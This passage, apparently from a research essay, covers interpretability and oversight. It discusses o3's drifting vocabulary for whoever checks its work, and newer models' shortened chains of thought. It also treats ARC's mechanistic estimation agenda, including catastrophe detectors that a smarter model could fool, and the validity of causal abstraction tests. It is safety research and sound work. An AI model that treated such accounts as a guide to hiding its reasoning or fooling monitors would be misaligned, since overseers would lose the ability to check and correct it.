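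Some commenters blame o3's unusual language on a poor training set-up. Other companies' models, some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English, and later OpenAI models may have picked up their habits from o3's transcripts. Others think that the meanings of words drift during reinforcement learning because nothing keeps them fixed, much as a person's private notes become unreadable to others. A commenter who worked on the o3 study adds that safety training seems to have caused almost all of the extreme repetition. Before that training, the model already used words with shifted meanings but did not get stuck in the same loops.

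The last account has the best support because it compares versions of one model at different points in training. The argument from other companies' models is weaker because their developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable. DeepSeek trained R1 this way after an earlier version, trained without readable examples, produced text that was hard to follow. According to the same discussion, Anthropic also trained the reasoning text of its earlier models directly, and its later models learned from examples of that text. So readable reasoning is poor evidence that a model would think in readable terms without such training.

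Drift can also leave text that looks ordinary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training. The model rarely used them at first. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was checking its work from outside the scenario it had been given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. A familiar word with a new meaning is harder to spot than repeated nonsense, and could get past both a casual reader and an automatic grader.

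The concept behind "watchers" is easy to understand once someone has worked out what the word refers to, so strange vocabulary need not mean strange concepts. The same transcripts also show something closer to a real mismatch between the model's concepts and people's. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and sometimes did the same with "training" and "evaluation". Schoen and Nitishinskaya struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation or in training. The model may have had one broad concept, something like "a situation in which my answer gets a score", where the researchers had two. People could learn that concept quickly, but a probe trained to separate training from evaluation might be based on a distinction the model does not make.

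Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model tries to work out facts about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought. The second model usually does worse with Astra's chains of thought than with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that leaves out the relevant evidence, including more chains of thought that are empty or nearly empty. Among longer chains of thought the gap mostly closes, though it persists on a few tasks. Astra seems able to do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. This could become a bigger obstacle than odd vocabulary, because investigators would have to look for the missing steps in the activations. Those steps may still be ordinary, like the working that people stop writing out as they get better at arithmetic.

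### How well people understand AI proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

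Nobody has read the whole AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and no paper accompanies it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was 60,000. Reading that many at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. Alpöge also said that he had deliberately made the proof longer and that most of it was probably unnecessary, so its length may be a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are.

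So far the ideas in the proof seem more familiar than its length suggests. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have not yet found any fundamentally new mathematics in it. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He is not a mathematician, though, and he mapped the proof by automatically analysing text and code. The map measures how widely the steps are spread across fields and how often a step in one field relies on a step in another. A proof could stay within well-known fields and still depend on a combination of ideas that nobody would recognise.

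Experts have started to explain the proof. The number theorist Jack Thorne has lectured on it to a packed theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For now, the proof resembles a problem that the natural latents theorem leaves open, in which a translation into human terms exists but is too long for anyone to follow. Every idea in the proof has an exact description in terms that mathematicians already accept, because new definitions in Lean have to be built from earlier ones, but mathematicians don't yet have a short description.

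Human experts were able to learn an earlier AI proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes on his blog that his colleague Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with GPT-6 Astra. She then gave two well-received whiteboard talks on it. She planned a further talk in Austin on 4 November, with an hour on established ideas in the field and an hour on the new construction.

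With a model's help, a few specialists therefore understood a new idea well enough within weeks to teach it. This resembles the proposal that models should teach people their concepts, in a subject where learners can check each step themselves. It also counts against Landymore's description of OpenAI's proofs as similarly incomprehensible, at least in this case. But Moshkovitz and her colleagues are among the people best placed to understand such a proof, and the conjecture was important enough to deserve their time. Hundreds of less important results may never get the same attention.

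De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved it and that mathematicians do not yet understand why it is true. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give more credit for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

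Even a proof that people fully understood would not show how the model found it. A model might discover a construction using concepts that no human has, then write it up in standard terms because Lean accepts nothing else. Or it might produce an unreadable proof made of very many ordinary steps, as Zador's comparison with Deep Blue suggests. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* likewise separates whether people can understand AI's scientific discoveries from whether they can see inside the model.

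### The STOC video rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with every submission to its 2027 meeting as evidence that authors understand their own papers. The programme committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The committee worries that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. It also expected far more papers than the roughly 800 submitted in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list now has 1,665.

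STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

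The rule responds to a fear that authors don't understand their papers, but the committee gives no estimate of how many don't, and it calls its new policies experiments. A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, since an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Understanding would be harder to fake if the author had to adapt the proof to a slightly different problem. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters on new positions for the same reason.

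## Mathematical standards that do not need a human reader

Testing an explanation on a grandmaster solving a new puzzle, or on a language model scoring a label, makes the result depend on how that reader interprets it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, wants to replace the reader with a calculation. In ARC's January 2026 post *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model is a mechanistic estimate of how well the model does its task, meaning a prediction deduced from the model's weights and structure rather than from running it on samples. The explanation's score depends on how accurate the estimate is and how much computation it takes. Since nobody has to find the explanation sensible, it can use concepts that no person has.

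### Compact proofs

The strictest kind of estimate is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers then looked for short proofs that a given network's accuracy was at least a certain value.

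The most obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, a one-line proof establishes that the accuracy is at least 0%. A proof that is shorter than the first and gives a higher bound than the second has to use knowledge of how the network works.

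Each of these networks has one attention head, a component that weights each token and then passes on information from it. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check the attention and the copying separately, and needs to consider far fewer combinations of numbers.

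| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the network's division into parts | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | how each part works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 ways of constructing proofs, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Mathematicians similarly have an intuition that short proofs offer more insight, and their experience with 17 million lines of Lean is consistent with that intuition.

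A mistaken interpretation cannot make one of these proofs false. The team first proved that their calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any network of this design, and only then ran it on a particular one. If the network doesn't work as they think, the bound is low but still valid. This is a big advantage over labels, because a plausible but mistaken label looks like a success. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for causal explanations that researchers have found by any other method.

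### Why the guarantees weaken

The fall from 95% to 70% comes from irregularities in the weights. The trained networks only roughly follow the algorithm, and a proof that doesn't check every combination has to assume that the leftover irregularities add up in the most damaging way, though in practice they mostly don't. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors".

It gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid having to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs many layers at once from a single set of features. Suppose the reconstruction of one layer is within $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ of the real activations. The bound for the next layer is

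$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ bounds the new error from predicting this layer's reconstruction from the last one's. If each of twelve layers could double a difference, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. The method gives meaningful bounds within single layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

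Part of $\tau_l$ comes from features that act together. A neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, and in a standard crosscoder the largest feature supplies only about 30% of that sum on average. Penalising this mixing of features during training raised the share to about 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so designers can reduce the mixing. But a researcher who knew exactly what every feature stood for would still not know what the layer does with several of them at once.

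ARC supported the work on compact proofs but concluded from it that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to rule out every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. This amounts to proving that there is no further structure, which is often much harder than finding structure.

### Heuristic explanations

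ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a weaker kind of argument. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by assuming there is no structure until someone points some out. For example, proving how often 0 occurs among the digits of π has long seemed out of reach, but treating the digits as random gives an estimate of one in ten. If someone later found a pattern, the estimate would change.

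Researchers already accept explanations of networks that fall short of proof. In one image classifier, a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves, and this connection seems to explain why the later neuron detects them. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

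Gabriel Wu applied the idea to the network that picks the largest of four numbers. His argument roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the errors, whereas the proof has to use worst-case bounds on them. His estimate was much closer to the network's real accuracy than the guarantee from any of the short proofs.

Heuristic explanations fail less safely than proofs. When researchers miss something about a network, they get a weak guarantee from a proof but a precise and possibly wrong number from a heuristic estimate. They could miss, for example, a hidden mechanism that cancels a visible one, which is also what they would worry about in a deceptive model. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for structure very thoroughly, so it is important to know when a search has gone far enough.

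### Surprise accounting on a small circuit

Surprise accounting is meant to answer that question. It measures surprise in bits, so an event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$. The score of an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. A lower sum means a better explanation. The sum resembles minimum description length, an older standard that adds the length of a theory to the length of what it leaves unexplained.

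ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit takes all eight inputs and combines them in pairs, through seven AND and OR gates, until one value is left. Many of the connections contain a NOT gate, which reverses the value. A final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits left over | Total |
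|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so each one adds one bit.

The first step is to note that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each output now has a surprise of $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256.

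Next come the NOT gates. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. At the first layer, exactly one of the two partners always has a NOT gate. At every later layer, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern costs 15 more bits. It means that partners start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation on average, because nobody has yet noticed how the AND and OR gates are arranged. By the time the signals reach the last gate the correlation is −0.125, so the chance that both are FALSE is

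$$\tfrac14(1 - 0.125) = 0.21875,$$

and the chance of TRUE is 0.78125. The pattern costs 15 bits and saves only about 15.08.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa, which adds seven more pairs and seven more bits. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise is left.

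There is probably no better explanation, because the designer built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. This construction forced exactly the 23 coincidences in the explanation. ARC proposes the same test for trained networks. Training selects the weights from many possibilities, and an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection. If a network has memorised some facts and nothing shorter explains its answers, a list of those facts counts as a full explanation.

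The example also shows how a search could go wrong. The NOT pattern barely improves the score by itself. The AND and OR pattern helps only in combination with the NOT pattern. Scored by the same method, adding it first would have made the explanation worse, raising the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which makes many small improvements. Such a search could easily discard both patterns before combining them.

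### Accuracy against compute

The second, more practical score compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling by giving both the same amount of computation and seeing which comes closer to the true value. Sampling is the usual way to estimate how often a network makes a mistake, by running it on random inputs and counting the mistakes. With $N$ inputs, the expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by $N$.

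ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, given the right explanation. This is the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be an explanation that is not much longer than the weights. The conjecture is that some estimator $G$ achieves

$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

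in roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the error to expect from that many samples. As written, there is a loophole, since $\pi$ could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by making the network's output depend on a second input, chosen at random, and requiring good estimates on average over its values. A short explanation can't list the answers to all of them.

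Suppose a circuit looks as though it should output TRUE half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference comes from structure, such as two parts that share inputs, $\pi$ can describe that structure. The other possibility is that only ten of the input bits matter and TRUE is, by chance, slightly rarer among their 1,024 combinations. The estimator can then check those combinations directly. In either case, the estimator should do no worse than sampling.

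For safety, the most useful case is estimating the probability of a rare event. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, anyone who knows this structure can estimate each chance from about a million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Sampling until the catastrophe itself occurs would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

ARC's principle depends on the term "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs out of $2^n$. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. If a mechanistic estimator's explanation suggests an average of 0, its estimate must be $100/2^n$, because the samples provide information about only those hundred inputs. This caution makes sense for a network that behaves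 well whenever it might be under test, even if it seems perverse in other cases.

ARC expects the explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would build the explanation during training by tracking structure as it appears in the weights, and might use as much computation as the training. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". If it worked, alien concepts would not be an obstacle, but people would get estimates without learning the concepts.

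### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, that ARC released as test cases. The ones it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. They read one number at a time and update a hidden state $h$ by the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The smallest network has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. A hand-built version with every weight set to 1 or −1 shows how it works. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The other neuron does the same with the numbers swapped, and the output compares the two neurons. The trained network works in nearly the same way, with slightly uneven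 weights.

ARC's account of the trained network costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them.
- 4 bits for checking which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space.
- 22 bits for two regions where the coefficients have to agree to within one part in 2,048.

Almost no surprise is left after that, and 40 bits is plausibly the amount of selection that training needed. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The estimated error rate is also very close to the measured one, and calculating it takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

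The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region one by one would take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to combine regions. Their estimate roughly matches the result from sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The researchers have not managed this with a 432-weight network that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate, because it has far too many regions to check. They looked for features instead, and found some very clear ones. Of the network's 16 neurons, one approximately records the largest number before the latest (or zero, if all were negative). Another records how much the latest number raised that maximum, and a third records how far the latest number falls short of it. Two more do the same as the third, but ignore one particular earlier number. These "leave-one-out"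 maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

However, most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those of the hand-built network. They also could not determine how the errors in their approximations add up. They therefore had no good estimate of the network's accuracy, so by their own standard they had not explained the network.

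The 432-weight network would probably have counted as a success under the human-interpretable standard. Five neurons have meanings precise enough to write as formulas, and a running maximum is easy for people to understand. A paper could have presented these neurons as the network's algorithm, with a working replica as support. Applying the numerical standard showed how much this explanation left out. The result doesn't suggest that the other 11 neurons represent concepts humans couldn't recognise, since they could easily be untidy mixtures of the same maxima.

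ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong announced a solution based on the idea that the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close to separate. The idea is sensible, but the code is private. In the summary, the accuracy supposedly calculated from the weights matches, to six decimal places, one measured by sampling. This is odd, because sampling that precisely would normally take tens of billions of runs. It seems more likely that the method sorted the errors in a sample by type and added them up again, which would not be an estimate from the weights.

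### Progress on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights were random, and the inputs followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

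The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without any sampling. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Deeper in the network, the activations depart from a bell curve, and the method describes these departures with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

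For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was around 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, though in theory they would do better than it in a wider network. Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but on an actual computer their code is often slower than sampling.

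The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually not include the event even once.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the missing step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. That step is the hard one because researchers can safely ignore most of the complicated statistics in a random network, but training may make a few of them crucial, and the method needs a way to identify those few. So far ARC has shown that calculation can beat sampling in random networks, which contain no learned concepts for interpretability to explain.

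ARC and the company AIcrowd have since run a public contest on random networks, with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants had to predict the average activations of deeper networks within a fixed limit on computation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October 2026.

The contest showed that a good score need not come from an explanation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the participant skye_nygaard (2026), describes a first-phase entry that used the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs for every network. It scored 4.2 times better than a sampling reference. The contest's rules allowed this kind of sampling, but it does not explain why a particular network behaves as it does. It is unclear whether most good entries were of this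 kind. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had beaten their own, and almost all of those 864 had no public description.

Accuracy for a given amount of compute is therefore not enough to identify an explanation. The estimate also has to be mechanistic, which ARC's researchers must judge case by case for now. They judge the method rather than whether a feature makes sense, so it is easier to agree, but this is still an informal human standard.

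### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as the best single backup. He thinks the approach's success depends mainly on two bets.

The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". When a simulation of billiard balls or a search algorithm gives a surprising result, people have eventually found reasons that predict it in essentially every case. Christiano thinks a network with trillions of weights differs from such systems only in being more complex, and considers the bet very likely to succeed.

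This is like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism without the requirement that people can understand the explanation. Dropping that requirement makes it much more plausible, because Nagel's point about minds with limited reach no longer applies. The historical record makes it look somewhat more plausible than it is, though, because mathematicians and physicists mostly study phenomena that they have some hope of understanding, while gradient descent is not restricted to solutions of that kind.

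Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it with similar effort. He gives this bet less than even odds. ARC needs only a heuristic explanation, so the bet is not undermined by cases like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians believed for generations without a proof. A short heuristic explanation for it has long existed. The hypothesis would follow if numbers with an even number of prime factors and numbers with an odd number were mixed as irregularly as heads and tails in a series of coin tosses.

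*AlgZoo* seems a more serious problem for this bet. Training a network with 432 weights takes very little computation, but researchers who put substantial effort into explaining it have not succeeded. Christiano could fairly reply that they were working largely by hand and that the bet is about automated search, but no automated search has yet succeeded where they failed. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

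He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. These predictions are unusually clear for a research programme, and the results so far don't suggest that 10% is too low.

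### Inputs from the real world

Estimating average behaviour requires a description of the inputs. For *AlgZoo* and the random networks, this description is a formula, but nobody can write down a formula for what people will type into a chatbot.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC accepts that deduction can't show how often people ask for homework help. He would learn such facts from samples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. He argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to fool them. In a simple case, where the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, estimating that average from the samples and calculating the rest is also more accurate than running every sample through the network.

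The division works less well when the inputs come from other AI systems, which may also have learned to look good. It is hard to draw inside a language model because much of what the model has learned consists of facts about the world. An explanation of the model's success has to get those facts from somewhere without also assuming that the model is honest. Separating the facts from the assumption of honesty is one of the ambitious goals to which Christiano gives a 10% chance.

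### Choosing what to estimate

Somebody also has to decide which number to estimate. How often a model will deceive its users has no exact definition, unlike its accuracy at finding the second-largest number. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* argues that the weights don't determine what should count. Following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted and on facts outside the model. A computation can be summarised correctly in endless ways, and nothing in it determines which of them matter to people.

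Christiano hopes to rely on questions about how likely outcomes are, as he explained when asked about chess programs. A mechanistic explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that it was not trying to win, since "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system". But anyone could ask how likely the program was to win a particular game. The estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying, because the explanation would include whatever inside the program made the difference. Similarly, people could ask how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it.

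This requires much less of people than reading a model's features, because they need a concept only for the outcome they care about, whatever concepts the model uses to reach it. Some outcomes are fairly easy to define, as the commenter grants, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without asking for confirmation.

For broader outcomes, ARC imagines a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a team of language models, that marks each output as catastrophic or not. An estimator would then calculate how often the detector flags an output as catastrophic. But a model smarter than the detector could fool it, so a perfectly accurate estimate of how often the detector flags outputs could still be wrong about how often catastrophes happen. This is the same gap as in ontology mismatch, where a reporter can learn to say what people would believe instead of what is true.

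Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated thoroughly at the most revealing moment, though he considers even this far from foolproof. He eventually wants to define statements by the causes of what people observe, so that "the diamond is there" means whatever normally makes the cameras show a diamond. He says his account of how to do this is far from complete. The ARC researcher says that choosing what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the agenda.

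A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would avoid some of these definitions by flagging cases where a good result was produced in an unusual way, such as when a camera shows a diamond in place because the camera was tampered with, rather than because the diamond is safe. The same researcher says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can either.

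## Causal, compression and usefulness tests

Researchers cannot yet meet ARC's standard even for a trained network with 432 weights, so testing an explanation of a language model today requires a less demanding standard. Researchers can check whether the explanation predicts what happens when they interfere with the network, count the bits needed to write it down, or see whether it helps with a practical task.

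### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction compares a network with a simple algorithm by changing matching parts of both and checking that they respond alike. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes $s = x + y$ and then $s + z$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 8 and save the part of its activations that supposedly stands for $s$, which should now represent 4 + 5 = 9.
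3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace that part with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network adds $y$ and $z$ first, and the researcher has mistaken that sum for $s$, the saved state represents 13 and the output is 1 + 13 = 14. A single swap can still mislead. If the second input were 4, 5, 6, the mistaken state would represent 11 and the output would be 12, which matches the algorithm's answer. Researchers therefore repeat the swap, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls an interchange intervention, on many pairs of inputs. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

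Networks rarely keep a variable in neurons of its own, so the researcher usually has to transform the activations first. Let $h_b$ be the $d$ activations on the first input and $h_s$ those on the second. An invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, rearranges them so that the first $k$ numbers stand for the variable. The activations after the swap are

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_{1..k},\ \phi(h_b)_{k+1..d}\big).$$

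Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a $\phi$ that makes the network's answers match the algorithm's. In the original version, $\phi$ had to be a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes applying the method to a network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers found no group of neurons that represented the variable "the first two are the same", but they found one after rotating the activations.

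This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the network has to use the variable in the expected way. It also doesn't require anyone to find a feature sensible. But researchers have to propose the algorithm, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) point out that there is no systematic way to choose which ones to test. If a network relies on a variable that nobody has thought of, the only sign might be that every familiar algorithm scores badly.

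### When every network passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables, and that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can still lead to any output.

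This is because an unrestricted map can do the algorithm's computation itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can use them as a label for that input. After a swap, it can send the combined state to whichever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires, and the rest of the network only has to output that answer.

In practice, a small reversible neural network can be flexible enough to serve as the map. Sutter and colleagues used such networks to test language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, recording the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. The team also followed a model with 410 million weights through training,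 and it began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect score at every point, including before training, whereas with linear maps the score rose roughly as the model learned.

Labels for SAE features also scored well on random networks. There is clearer evidence of what went wrong with the map, which failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not seen in training. Its earlier success apparently came from learning facts about particular names and had little to do with the network's own method.

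### Several explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, very different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either case.

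The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 distinct perfect matches to the network's neurons between them. They also started from the network and found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone. On average, they could read each part as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm.

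Some of these counts are less worrying than they look. A network in which 85 parts can each do the job may have spare capacity, and many of the 159 matches put the same algorithm in different neurons. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, as we would expect if spare capacity were the cause. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both passed the test perfectly, since the test is meant to tell them apart.

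Nobody knows how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but think someone should show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest that researchers could instead accept several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network.

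That may be enough for control, but it isn't enough to show that a network uses human concepts. Researchers have to think of an algorithm before they can test it, so if several explanations pass and only one uses familiar concepts, they will probably find and publish that one.

### Limits on the map

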